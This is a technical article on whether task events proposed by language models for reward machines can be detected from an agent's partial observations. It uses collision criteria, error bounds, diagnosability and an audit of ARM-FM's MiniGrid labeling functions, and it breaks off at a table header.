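# Checking whether task events proposed by a language model can be detected from an agent's observations

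## Reward machines, event vocabularies and what an agent can observe

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment step by step. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many episodes it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A reward machine is one way to write down the rule that produces these numbers. It is a finite-state automaton whose input at each step is a list of the task events that occurred, such as the agent taking the key or the door opening. Some of these lists make it change state, and it outputs a reward when it does.

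Engineers first wrote the list of possible events by hand, and since about 2024 researchers have also used language models to write it. A language model can easily propose an event that sounds sensible but that the agent can't detect from its observations, such as a key lying inside a closed box. A reward machine that depends on this event may work in a simulator, where code can read the key's location from the simulator's state, but fail on a robot, which has only its observations.

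### The machine

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP): a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, and a reward $r(s, a, s')$ that depends only on the latest transition. A task such as "open the door after taking the key" is awkward to express this way, because opening the door should be rewarded only if the agent has already taken the key. One can always fix this by adding the relevant history to the state, and a reward machine is a compact, readable way to do so.

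Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the machine over a finite set $\mathcal{P}$ of propositions. A proposition is a true-or-false statement about the environment at one step, and it reports an event. The whole set $\mathcal{P}$ is the event vocabulary. At each step the machine reads a label $\sigma \subseteq \mathcal{P}$, which contains exactly the propositions that are true at that step. The machine itself is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

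- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, $u_0$ is the initial one, and $F$ is a set of terminal states that end the episode.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ gives the next machine state for each current state and label ($2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of all possible labels).
- $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward.

Strictly, this is their *simple* reward machine. In the general form, $\delta_r$ returns a reward function for each machine state, but this difference doesn't affect event detection.

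*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) includes a task in MiniGrid, a library of small two-dimensional grid worlds, in which the agent must pick up a key and then open a door. The reward machine for this task has three states: $u_0$ before the agent has the key, $u_1$ while it holds the key, and a terminal $u_2$ once the door is open. The paper's transition conditions are temporal-logic formulas, but two plain propositions are enough to show how the machine works. `key_taken` is true at the step where the agent picks up the key, and `door_opened` is true at the step where the door opens. The machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ on any label that contains `key_taken`, and from $u_1$ to $u_2$ on any label that contains `door_opened`, with a reward of 1 for the second move. On every other label, it stays in its current state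 and gives a reward of 0.

| Step | In the grid | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent walks towards the key | $\emptyset$ | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | agent picks up the key | {`key_taken`} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | agent walks to the door | $\emptyset$ | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | agent opens the door | {`door_opened`} | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 1 |

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) calls such a sequence of machine states, labels and rewards a run. The labels alone determine the run. If the program that reports `key_taken` misses the pickup at step 2, the label sequence becomes $\emptyset, \emptyset, \emptyset$, {`door_opened`}, the machine is still in $u_0$ when the door opens, and the agent receives no reward even though it did the task correctly. A false `key_taken` at step 1 moves the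 machine to $u_1$ too early. The reward is Markovian over pairs $(s, u)$ of environment state and machine state, so the agent normally uses both to choose its actions, and it may head for the locked door while the key is still on the floor.

People accept this dependence on labels because the machine can help a great deal. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained agents five times per grid size, with and without their machine and its formulas, under identical hyperparameters. On a 12×12 grid the average reward was 0.979 with the machine and 0.197 without it. (On a 7×7 grid it made no difference: both versions averaged about 0.97.)

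### Where the labels come from

The labeling function $L$ connects the environment to the machine by specifying which propositions hold at each step. It matters whether $L$ takes the simulator state or the observation as input. The simulator state is everything the environment stores, including what the agent never sees. The observation is what the environment gives the agent at one step, such as an image or a vector of numbers. In an MDP the two are the same. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which depends on the state $s_t$ but may not reveal all of it.

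Papers on reward machines differ in what the labelling function $L$ takes as input. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2020) use state-action-state triples, $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$, as do Xu and colleagues. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also uses these triples, for what it calls a "(perfect) labelling function". Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, define their ideal labelling function on single states. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, replace the states in the 2020 definition with observations, so $L$ takes a triple $(o, a, o')$. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, use a single observation. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues start with state triples, then extend $L$ to the whole sequence of states and actions so far, because they want propositions like "the car has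 been too close for ten steps".

Whether an event is detectable is an open question only when $L$ reads states and the agent observes less than the full state. If $L$ reads states and the agent observes the full state, every proposition is a function of what the agent observes, so detectability holds by assumption. If $L$ reads observations, detectability holds by construction, because a proposition that the observation does not determine is not a function on observations and cannot enter the vocabulary until someone narrows its meaning. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues narrow a proposition in this way. Their agent sees a 5×5 region in front of it, and their proposition for "the ball is next to the key" is true only if this holds *within the agent's visual field*.

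Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) model this case explicitly in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. A true labeling function over state triples determines the reward, but the agent has no access to it. Instead, the agent gets an "abstraction model", a function of the observations and actions so far, which may be wrong. They also prove that showing the agent the true labels as well can change the optimal behaviour in a POMDP but never in an MDP.

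In other work, readers can easily lose track of which case applies. The 2019 and 2020 definitions informally describe the vocabulary as events that the agent detects or can detect, but the formal $L$ takes states as input. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues assume in their preliminaries that the agent observes the full state, but their MiniGrid agent receives a partial 7×7 view. A reader cannot tell from the type of $L$ alone whether a given event could still be detected outside the simulator. These mismatches are not errors in those papers, because their labels come from code that runs beside the environment.

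Deleting every doubtful proposition does not solve the problem either. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* points out that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the episode. The vocabulary must be rich enough to express the task but simple enough to detect from observations, and for some tasks these requirements may conflict.

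### How language models came to write the vocabulary

Toro Icarte and colleagues (2020) wrote the vocabulary for their office gridworld themselves. It has eight propositions: coffee, mail, the office, decorations that the agent must not break, and four marked locations. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) had a GPT model describe a task in steps, map the steps to a given set of propositions and turn the result into an automaton. A second prompt format omits the given set. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had a foundation model write the reward machine, the events and the Python labeling functions from a task description and a picture of the environment. In RM-VLM, Parac and Ardon had a language model write one set of propositions for a group of tasks and then a machine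 for each task. A separate vision-language model determines from images which propositions hold.

An engineer who adds an event by hand probably has a sensor or a line of code in mind for it, but a language model working from a task description may not. The driving example of Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues uses propositions for a green light, a car on the left and a pedestrian on the right, which is how anyone would describe a right turn. Li and colleagues note that a real vehicle must judge much the same facts, the colour of the light and whether a pedestrian is crossing, from noisy or obstructed cameras and laser scanners.

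### Four questions in one

Asking of a proposition "is it detectable?" runs together at least four questions, and the answers can differ.

1. Does the current observation, or one transition between observations, fix the value? If so, the proposition is observation-readable.
2. Does the whole history of observations and actions fix it? A proposition is history-readable if the history settles it and the current observation alone does not. If even the history leaves it open, it is a hidden-state proposition.
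3. Can code with access to the simulator state compute it?
4. Does an actual detector, meaning the program or trained model that is supposed to compute the proposition in practice, get it right?

The environment and its interface determine whether observations or histories fix a proposition's value, regardless of the detector used. The detector's accuracy must be tested empirically, since a detector can be inaccurate even when the observations fix the value. Li and colleagues give the example of a mining robot that must dig up gold and bring it to a depot. The robot observes its position in the grid, and the gold is always in the same four cells, so position and action together fix whether it has just dug up gold. But the robot doesn't know which cells contain gold and has only a guess for each. If it counts every cell it rates at 50% or more as gold, it is right everywhere except at one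 cell of iron pyrite, which it rates at 60%. If it digs there, it mistakes the pyrite for gold, and its estimate of the machine state is wrong for the rest of the episode.

The cookie domain of Toro Icarte and colleagues (2021) shows the difference between what an agent can tell from its current observation and what it can tell from its history. The agent moves between three rooms and a hallway and sees only the room it is in. A button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. Right after the button press, the agent can't tell which room the cookie is in, even from its full history. If it then looks into the blue room and finds no cookie, its history implies that the cookie is in the green room. Its current observation alone doesn't imply this, because an empty blue room looks the same when there is no cookie anywhere. The vocabulary has no proposition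 for "the cookie is in the green room". Its propositions cover the colour of the current room, a cookie in the same room, a button press and a cookie eaten, all of which the agent can check on the spot. One of the paper's reward machines stores the inference in its memory, as a state that it reaches only when these labels imply that the cookie is in the green room.

Testing whether an event can be detected with access to the simulator is a much weaker test than any of the others, since code can usually read whatever the simulator stores. Parac and Ardon remark that labeling functions often rely on the environment's internal state, which may be unavailable with images or in the real world. Even if every proposition in a vocabulary has working simulator code, the agent may still be unable to detect them from its observations.

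### The closed box

In Farama Foundation's *Key In Box*, a MiniGrid environment, the agent must unlock a door using a key that is in a box in the same room. The agent's image is a 7×7 array of tiles, each encoded as three numbers for object type, colour and state. According to an older version of the Farama Foundation page, the state number indicates whether a door is open, closed or locked. The encoding has no number for the contents of a box, so a red box with a key in it and an empty red box produce the same tile.

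The environment does not yet pose a detection problem. The key always starts in the box, so a detector that reports "the key is in the box" until the agent opens the box is always right. The uncertainty has to come from the environment as well as from the encoding. We therefore assume that the key starts in the box in half of the episodes and on the floor of the next room in the other half. We also assume that a language model proposes the proposition `key_in_box`, for example because the task description reads "get the key from the box if it is there, otherwise search the next room".

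At the first step, the agent cannot determine `key_in_box` from its observation or from its history, which consists of that one observation. Walking around the box does not reveal the value. Opening the box does, and so does finding the key in the next room, but a single history that leaves the value undetermined is enough to make this a hidden-state proposition. Simulator code can compute it at any step with one lookup. A detector that works from images can only guess while the box is closed, so its score then depends on how often the key is in the box. Always answering "true" is right in half of the episodes here, and would be right in nine out of ten if the environment put the key in the box that often.

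Two similar propositions are easier to detect. `box_opened`, true at the step where the agent opens the box, is observation-readable as long as the box is in view before and after. `key_seen_in_box`, true from the moment the agent has opened the box and found the key, is history-readable, because the agent may later carry the key to another room, where the current image does not show where the key came from. A machine that branches on `key_seen_in_box` needs only the agent's observations and some memory. However, it expresses a slightly different task from the one the language model wrote, because it cannot branch until the agent has looked in the box.

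## When a proposition can be computed from observations

`key_in_box` is undetectable at the first step because the agent sees the same image whether the red box is empty or has a key in it. Two situations form a collision when they give the agent the same observation but the proposition has different values in them. A proposition is a function of what the agent observes exactly when it has no collisions.

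### The collision criterion

Let $x$ be a situation, meaning a state if the labeling function reads single states, or a transition $(s, a, s')$ if it reads transitions. Write $p(x)$ for the value of the proposition in $x$, either 0 or 1, and $O(x)$ for what the agent observes there: $o$ for a state, $(o, a, o')$ for a transition. A situation is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it with probability above zero. The criterion is then:

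> A proposition $p$ is observation-readable if and only if $p(x) = p(y)$ for all reachable situations $x$ and $y$ with $O(x) = O(y)$.

The proof takes one line in each direction.

- If some function $f$ satisfies $p(x) = f(O(x))$ in every reachable situation, then $O(x) = O(y)$ implies $p(x) = p(y)$, so there is no collision.
- If there is no collision, all reachable situations with the same observation $o$ share one value of $p$, and setting $f(o)$ to that value defines the function.

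The second line constructs a detector, but only as a lookup table with one entry per possible observation. This table would be too large to write out for a 7×7 image with three numbers per tile, and the proof doesn't guarantee that a shorter program exists.

If the sensors are noisy, one state can produce several observations. The criterion still works if the situation includes the observation the agent received. Two states then collide if both can produce the same observation but $p$ differs between them.

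Let $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ be the observations and actions up to step $t$. Two reachable trajectories form a history collision if they produce the same history but $p$ has different values at their last step. By the same argument as above, with $h_t$ in place of $o$, the history determines $p$ if and only if there are no history collisions. Since the history includes the latest observation, every history collision is also an observation collision, but the converse is false. A proposition is history-readable if it has observation collisions but no history collisions, and it is a hidden-state proposition if it has at least one history collision.

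Whether a proposition can be computed from observations depends on which states are reachable. In the original Key In Box environment, where the key always starts in the box, `key_in_box` has observation collisions but no history collisions. The observation collisions occur because an agent facing a blank wall gets the same image before and after it has emptied the box. Starting the key elsewhere in half of the episodes adds history collisions, even though the agent's interface is the same. An audit of a vocabulary is therefore valid only for the starting conditions it assumed.

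Li and colleagues prove that access to the true labels can change the optimal behaviour in a POMDP, using an example that is effectively the closed box reduced to two states. The environment starts in $s^{(0)}$ or $s^{(1)}$ with equal probability and stays there. The agent receives the same observation in both states and earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the state. The only proposition is true in $s^{(0)}$ and false in $s^{(1)}$, so every history, however long, is compatible with both values. The agent can therefore only guess the state unless it has access to the labels, which identify the state after one step.

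Their definition of a history leaves out rewards because, in this example, a single reward would reveal the state. The reward machine computes rewards from the true labels, so a detector with access to the reward has indirect access to the label. Li and colleagues assume that the agent sees rewards only during training, so an analysis of what it can detect after training has to exclude them too.

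A proposition may be computable from most observation histories but not from a few. In Traffic Light, a MiniGrid task that Li and colleagues built, the agent has a forward-facing camera, and one proposition reports that it ran a red light. The agent sees the colour when it drives forwards through the intersection, but not when it drives through in reverse. Because the green and red phases have random lengths, its history is then often compatible with either colour. It can sometimes infer the colour, since yellow always lasts exactly one step, and an agent that sees yellow and immediately turns round can infer that the light is now red. The definition still classifies this as a hidden-state proposition, but a list of the histories that don't determine its value is more useful than the classification to someone who wants to repair it.

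### The lowest possible error

The criterion treats a proposition that is uncertain at one step in a thousand the same as one that is equally likely to be true or false at every step. A statistical version of the criterion distinguishes the two cases.

Take a distribution over situations, for example the one from which someone recorded a set of episodes, and let $q(o)$ be the probability that $p$ is true given the observation $o$. A detector that answers "true" on $o$ is wrong with probability $1 - q(o)$, and one that answers "false" is wrong with probability $q(o)$. If it answers at random, its error is a weighted average of these two numbers, so it can't be lower than the smaller one. Averaging over observations gives, for every detector that takes $o$ as input,

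$$\Pr(\text{error}) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_o\big[\min(q(o),\, 1 - q(o))\big].$$

A detector achieves this floor by answering "true" exactly when $q(o) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$. The floor is zero when $q(o)$ is 0 or 1 for every observation that occurs, which is the case if there are no collisions. For a detector that uses the history, $q(h)$ replaces $q(o)$. Using the history cannot raise the floor, because the detector can ignore everything except the last observation.

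A larger or better-trained detector can't reduce the error below the floor, since its output is still a function of the same inputs. Li and colleagues use this fact to prove that replacing one detector with another never changes the optimal behaviour in their framework. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of that work, already noted that even the best possible estimate of the labels can be wrong when the environment is partially observable.

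If a key is in the closed box half of the time, $q = 0.5$ and the error floor is 50%, so no detector beats a coin toss. If the key is present nine times out of ten, $q = 0.9$ and the floor drops to 10%, which a detector reaches by always answering "true". (Answering "true" at random nine times out of ten is worse, with an error of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$.) This optimal detector is 90% accurate, but it ignores the observations and is wrong about every empty box. If half of the recorded steps show the box open with its contents visible, and the detector is right on all of those, its accuracy rises to 95%, but it still never recognises an empty closed box. An accuracy figure for such a proposition therefore means little without the base rate and a separate count for the steps on which the box is closed.

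The lowest possible error rate for a whole label can be much higher than for each proposition in it. In the Kitchen task from the 2022 paper, a household robot must make sure three chores are done, and each is already done at the start with probability 1/3. The robot can't tell from outside the kitchen, so the best answer for each chore is "not done", which is wrong a third of the time. If the chores are independent, all three answers are right with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%. The reward machine receives the three values together as one label, so the most accurate detector possible gets this label wrong in about 70% of episodes.

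Waiting doesn't help the robot either. A chore that is unfinished stays unfinished until the robot does it, so a hundred looks at the kitchen door carry as much information as one. (How to maintain a belief over machine states when errors are linked in this way is a matter for training.)

### Why the floor depends on who collected the data

The value of $q(o)$ depends on the environment and on the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, because the policy determines how often each situation arises. Suppose that the key starts in the box half of the time, that the box has a lid that opens and closes, and that the agent can put things inside. Under a policy where the agent wanders around and never touches the box, the key is inside in half of the recorded images of the closed box, so $q = 0.5$ and the floor is 50%.

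Another policy tidies up. It opens the box, fetches the key from the next room if necessary, puts it in and closes the lid. Suppose each of its episodes contains 10 images of the closed box from before the check and 80 identical ones from after the tidying, and no others. The key is in the box in half of the earlier images and all of the later ones, so

$$q = \frac{10 \times 0.5 + 80 \times 1}{90} \approx 0.94,$$

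and the floor is about 6%. The environment and the image haven't changed. Someone who tests a detector on the tidy agent's recordings will report 94% accuracy, and the same detector will be right half of the time when the wandering agent uses it.

Li and colleagues remark that the probability of each machine state given the full history $h_t$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the same holds for $q(h_t)$. The joint probability of a state trajectory and a history is the product of the environment's probabilities (for the starting state, transitions and observations) and the policy's action probabilities $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$. The action probabilities depend only on the history, so they are the same for every state trajectory that fits it, and they cancel when one divides by the probability of the history.

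This argument fails if the policy that collected the data had access to more than the agent's observations. For example, a demonstrator that can read the simulator state might walk to the box only when there is a key inside. Its actions then reveal whether the key is there, so a detector trained on its histories will seem very accurate until the agent chooses its own actions. Even without such a leak, the average error depends on the policy, because policies differ in how often they produce hard histories.

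### Three variants of the box

Small changes to the story put `key_in_box` in different classes. The box here has a lid, as in the tidying example.

*The agent itself put the key in the box.* Every episode starts with the agent holding the key next to an open, empty box, and nobody else is around. Once the lid is closed, the image is the same with or without a key inside, so there are observation collisions. The history includes every action that puts the key in or takes it out, so there are no history collisions. The proposition is history-readable, and a detector needs only one bit of memory.

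*Another actor may have removed it.* Suppose that at each step on which the agent isn't looking, another actor takes the key with probability 1%. After one unseen step, two trajectories fit the same history, one with the key in the box and one without, so the proposition is now a hidden-state proposition. After $n$ unseen steps, the key is still there with probability $0.99^n$. The floor, which is the best detector's error, is therefore 1% after one step, about 18% after 20 steps, and almost 50% after 69. It then falls, because the key is more likely to be gone than present and the best detector reports it gone. A designer could reasonably keep the proposition if the agent is never away for more than a few steps, and should probably drop it otherwise.

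If the image shows the contents of an open box, the agent can see whether the key is inside when it lifts the lid. This doesn't make `key_in_box` itself observation-readable, because its value at earlier steps is as uncertain as before. The narrower proposition "the agent opens the box and there is a key inside" is observation-readable, because the images before and after the action determine its value. Whether this holds also depends on how the image is encoded. A MiniGrid tile can't show both an open box and a key inside it, so the narrower proposition is readable there only if opening the box makes the key appear in the image.

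| Proposition and story | Observation collision? | History collision? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `key_in_box`, agent put the key in, nobody else present | yes | no | history-readable |
| `key_in_box`, another actor may take the key unseen | yes | yes | hidden-state |
| "agent opens the box and a key is inside", contents visible | no | no | observation-readable |

### Events that come to light later

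When the agent opens the lid, it also learns something about earlier steps, and the classification misses this. If the agent finds the box empty, and the key was there when the lid was last open, someone has removed the key since then. The agent's observation history now determines this fact, although it didn't when the key was removed.

Control engineers have studied such delayed detection since the 1990s under the name diagnosability. They model a machine as a discrete-event system, a finite automaton whose transitions are labeled with events. Sensors report some events and miss others, including faults such as a valve getting stuck. Sampath (1998) writes in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* that the approach applies whenever a failure distinctly changes the system's status without necessarily halting it. Removing a key fits this description well.

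Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability in 1995. A fault is diagnosable if there is a number $k$ such that, once the fault has happened and at least $k$ more events have followed, every run with the same observations also contains the fault. In the terms used above, trajectories with and without the fault may collide, but only for a bounded time. Cassez (2009), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, states this as a requirement on a monitor. The monitor must output 0 on every run without a fault and 1 on every run in which at least $\Delta$ steps have passed since the fault. In between, it may output anything.

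The 1995 paper also gave a test, which first constructs the monitor and can take exponential time. *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) replaced it with a polynomial-time test that runs two copies of the system side by side. The version Cassez describes works as follows.

1. Copy 1 behaves like the system and remembers whether the fault has happened. Copy 2 also behaves like the system but never has the fault.
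2. The copies take every observable event together. Each of them can take unobservable events alone.
3. If the pair can run forever after copy 1 has had the fault, with copy 1 taking infinitely many steps, the fault is not diagnosable. Otherwise it is.

Every joint run is a pair of trajectories with the same observations. If a joint run continues forever after the fault, the observations never distinguish the two trajectories.

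In a four-state example, an agent on patrol alternates between walking a round and looking into the box. While the agent is away, another actor may take the key, and nobody puts it back.

| State | Key | Observable event | Unobservable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | in the box | `walk` → B | none |
| B | in the box | `see_key` → A | `removal` → D |
| C | gone | `walk` → D | none |
| D | gone | `see_empty` → C | none |

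Both copies start in A, which gives the pair (A, A). The only possible move is a joint `walk` to (B, B). From there, both copies can take `see_key` back to (A, A), or copy 1 can take `removal` alone, which leads to (D, B). In (D, B) the next event of copy 1 has to be `see_empty`, while copy 2 can only take `see_key`. They have no event in common, so the joint run ends. No run continues after the removal, and the removal is diagnosable: the next look reveals it. (Copy 1 needs no extra memory here, because only a removal leads to C or D.)

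Now suppose the agent can skip the look and walk another round. This adds a `walk` event from B to B and another from D to D, so the pair (D, B) can loop back to itself on `walk` indefinitely. However many times the agent walks, its observations remain compatible with both a full and an empty box, so the removal is no longer diagnosable. Cassez points out that standard model-checking tools can run the test and provide a counterexample, which here is this loop.

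The agent in the changed example could still find out about the removal at any time by looking. In *Diagnosability Verification for Automata and Petri Nets*, a preprint from March 2026, Miao, Jančar and colleagues call this weak diagnosability, which means that after every fault, some continuation reveals it. Under strong diagnosability, the property in the 1995 definition, every continuation reveals it. The difference matters in reinforcement learning because the agent chooses the continuation. The agent will learn of a strongly diagnosable event whatever its policy is, but if the event is only weakly diagnosable, an agent that never looks will not learn of it.

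For a single automaton, the running time of the two-copy test grows with the square of the number of states. Cassez shows that a diagnosable fault is always detected within $2 \cdot |Q|^2$ steps, where $|Q|$ is the number of states. For the patrol this bound is 32 steps, though one step is enough. Miao and colleagues show that a substantially faster test would refute a well-established conjecture in complexity theory. Their algorithm for testing weak diagnosability takes time exponential in the number of states, which they prove is the best possible under similar conjectures.

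### From machine faults to task events

None of these four papers is about reward machines or vocabularies written by language models, so applying diagnosability to such vocabularies is an inference. It is fairly safe mathematically, because the two-copy test does not require the unobserved event to be a failure. In *Diagnosability Testing with Satisfiability Algorithms*, Rintanen and Grastien describe diagnosability as closely related to more general questions about whether one can know given facts about a system's behaviour. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) use a similar product of two automata for another purpose. They run a learned reward machine in parallel with the true one to prove how much data suffices for learning.

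The transfer is incomplete because diagnosability concerns whether an event has happened at some point, whereas a proposition like `key_in_box` has a value at every step. In the patrol, knowing that the key has been removed is enough to know that the box is empty, because nobody returns the key. If the actor could put it back, the agent might know that a removal had happened and still not know whether the box was empty.

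Late labels can also change the reward. Suppose a machine rewards the agent for ringing an alarm after a key has disappeared. The key disappears at step 5, the agent rings the alarm at step 7 for some other reason, and it looks into the box at step 9. Under the true labels, the key disappears before the alarm, so the agent gets the reward. A detector that reports the disappearance only at step 9 places it after the alarm, so the agent gets no reward. A vocabulary whose events are diagnosable with a delay is therefore safe only for machines that tolerate that delay.

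The usual definition of diagnosability assumes that the system runs forever, but episodes end, and an agent may reach the exit before it looks again. Cassez therefore adds an unobservable loop to every state in which the system would stop. If an episode can end while the removal is still undetected, copy 1 can then repeat this loop forever, and the test correctly reports that the removal isn't diagnosable.

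### What the analysis needs

All of this requires a model of the environment. Cassez assumes that the system's behaviour is known and available as a finite automaton, which is rarely true of a simulator and even less often of a physical environment such as a kitchen. Somebody has to write the model, and any omission carries over into the verdict. If the modeller forgets that another actor can open the box, the analysis will classify `key_in_box` as history-readable, with a proof that is valid only for the incomplete model.

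Size is a problem even when the parts of the model are simple. The number of combined states is the product of the numbers for the parts, so Miao and colleagues give a running time of $O(n^{2k})$ for $k$ modules with up to $n$ states each, and they consider a fundamentally faster algorithm unlikely. Five modules with ten states each, say for the agent's position, the box, the key, the door and another actor, already make $10^5$ combined states and $10^{10}$ pairs of them. The practical solution is to model only the few parts of the environment that are relevant to the proposition, as in the four-state patrol, though choosing them takes judgement.

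Without a model, one can search recorded episodes for collisions instead. Pixel noise from real cameras complicates this search because it makes every image unique. A recording may therefore contain no exact collisions, even for a closed box whose contents the camera cannot see.

A favourable verdict doesn't guarantee an accurate detector either, as with the mining robot that mistook pyrite for gold. Li and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in Colour Matching, where a simulated robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour and the propositions report which pillars are within range. Although they describe the environment as nearly fully observable and trained their detectors on about 3.7 million interactions, the estimates were least certain when the car stayed close to the distance at which a pillar counts as reached. There, a small error in the estimated distance changes the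 label.

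## Having the model write labeling code against the observation interface

Formal analysis requires someone to write a model of the environment first. It takes less work to have the language model write a function for each proposition it proposes, then run these functions in the environment itself. The functions' inputs determine what this check shows about detectability. Functions with access to the simulator can compute almost any proposition, but if they receive only the agent's observations, the language model has to drop `key_in_box`, redefine it or guess.

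### What running the code catches

The basic check has five steps:

1. List every event name in the reward machine's transitions.
2. Have the language model write one function per event, and compare the two lists of names.
3. Call every function at every step of several episodes, at least one of which completes the task.
4. Stop at any exception, and at any return value other than true or false.
5. List the functions that returned the same value throughout.

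Step 2 finds events with no implementation. Creus Castanver and colleagues give the machines and labeling functions for four MiniGrid tasks, and all 21 events in these machines have a labeling function. KeyCorridor also has a function, `reached_goal`, that its machine never uses.

Checking the machine for internal consistency is just as easy. The printed machine for Craftium, a Minecraft-like world in which the agent must mine a diamond, declares the states $u_0$ to $u_3$ but has a transition to $u_4$. It also assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions from $u_0$ to $u_1$ that it doesn't define. A few lines of code would have found these errors, though they may be misprints, since the agent did learn the whole task.

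If the model invents an attribute, such as `env.box_contents`, Python raises an error at step 4 when it evaluates that expression. Wrong types are harder to notice. For example, `return env.carrying and env.carrying.type == "key"` returns `None` instead of `False` when the agent carries nothing, so a test for exactly `False` elsewhere in the code would fail.

Some invented attributes get past step 4. Python evaluates an expression only when the program reaches it, so a misspelled attribute in a branch for boxes causes no error in an environment without boxes. Defensive code can also hide the mistake. Several of the printed functions use `getattr(obj, "is_open", False)`, which returns `False` if the object has no `is_open` attribute. If the model had written `is_opened` there, the function would always have reported the door as closed, without raising an exception. Step 5 finds this mistake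 if the door opens in at least one test episode.

Researchers also check generated code in work that doesn't use reward machines. In *Text2Reward* (2023), a language model writes reward functions for robots and receives any error messages from running them so that it can correct the code. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) also includes checks on the code its language model writes. Such checks get the code to run but don't test whether the agent could have computed the same values from its observations.

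### What ARM-FM's functions read

In ARM-FM, GPT-4o first writes the reward machine and then receives it in a second prompt, which asks for the labeling functions. Each function must have exactly the name of its event and take the environment object `env` as its only argument. It must return true if the condition holds in the current state. The prompt for DoorKey, a task with one key, one locked door and a goal square, tells the model to use only these parts of `env`:

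- `env.grid.get(i, j)`, the object in any cell of the grid
- `env.agent_pos` and `env.agent_dir`, the agent's absolute position and its direction
- `env.carrying`, the object that the agent holds
- `env.width` and `env.height`, the size of the grid

It also describes a few attributes of the objects, such as `is_open` and `is_locked` for doors. The prompts for other tasks have the same structure but a different mission and interface details.

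Nothing on this list is an observation. The printed labeling functions all take `env` and would return the same values if the agent observed nothing, although a figure caption in the paper describes them as evaluating "environment observations".

Because the functions don't receive the action or the previous state, they can't express an event such as "the door opens at this step". They express standing conditions instead, such as "some door is open". The prompt also demands one function for every event in the machine, so the model has no way at this stage to reject an event as undetectable. (A second model and sometimes a human review the results, but the instructions for checking the functions use the same list of simulator attributes.)

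The four printed sets contain 22 functions, and none of them uses a part of `env` outside the DoorKey list. They fall into four groups by what they read:

- Twelve read only the carried object.
- Four search the whole grid for a door that is open or unlocked.
- Five look up the cell under the agent, and two of these also read the carried object.
- One reads the agent's absolute column.

A proposition's name doesn't always match what its code computes. In KeyCorridor, `opened_red_door` is true only when the agent is standing in the open red doorway, so it stays false if the agent opens the door but doesn't step into the doorway. For an audit, the proposition is whatever the function computes, and the name is at most a hint about what the model intended.

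### What a MiniGrid agent observes

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes the library's environments as POMDPs. By default, the agent receives the direction it is facing, a text stating its mission, and an image covering 7×7 tiles, with the three numbers per tile described above. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* gives the object codes, which include 0 for an unseen tile, 4 for a door, 5 for a key and 7 for a box. For a door, the third number is 0 if open, 1 if closed and 2 if locked.

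The code that produces this image encodes only the tiles the agent can see, so a door behind a wall appears as "unseen" unless the option `see_through_walls` is on. The option is off by default according to *API Reference*, an unofficial documentation page, but Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* turns it on in its example, with a comment about speed. Two environments built with the same library can therefore differ in whether the agent sees a door behind a wall.

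The image shows what the agent is carrying, because MiniGrid places the carried object on the agent's own tile, in the middle of the bottom row. Printing that tile before and after a pickup confirms this. If the agent carries nothing, the tile looks empty, even if the agent is standing in a doorway.

MiniGrid's observation has no field for the agent's absolute position. EnvPool, a library with its own version of MiniGrid, likewise includes only an image, a direction and a mission in the observation, and returns the absolute position separately. MiniGrid's observation also has no field for the contents of a box. This affects more than one task, since Farama Foundation's *Obstructed Maze Dlhb* also hides its keys in boxes.

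MiniGrid also has an optional full view, which replaces the 7×7 image with the whole grid. Unlike the partial view, it doesn't show what the agent is carrying. According to Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*, the full view overwrites the agent's cell with a code for the agent and its direction, and it has no field for the carried object. An agent with the full view must work out by elimination whether it holds the key. This is easy in DoorKey, because the only key is either visible on the grid or in the agent's hand.

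When the box is closed, the key's location can't always be inferred by elimination. In the earlier variant of Key In Box, the key may start on the floor of the next room instead. If the full view shows a closed box and no key, either the key is in the box, or the agent picked it up in the next room and is carrying it. Both situations can produce the same image, so `has_key` and `key_in_box` each have an observation collision, even though MiniGrid calls this view fully observable. The history resolves the ambiguity because the first image shows whether there is a key on the floor.

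### Three functions against two views

| ARM-FM function | What it reads | Default 7×7 view | Full view |
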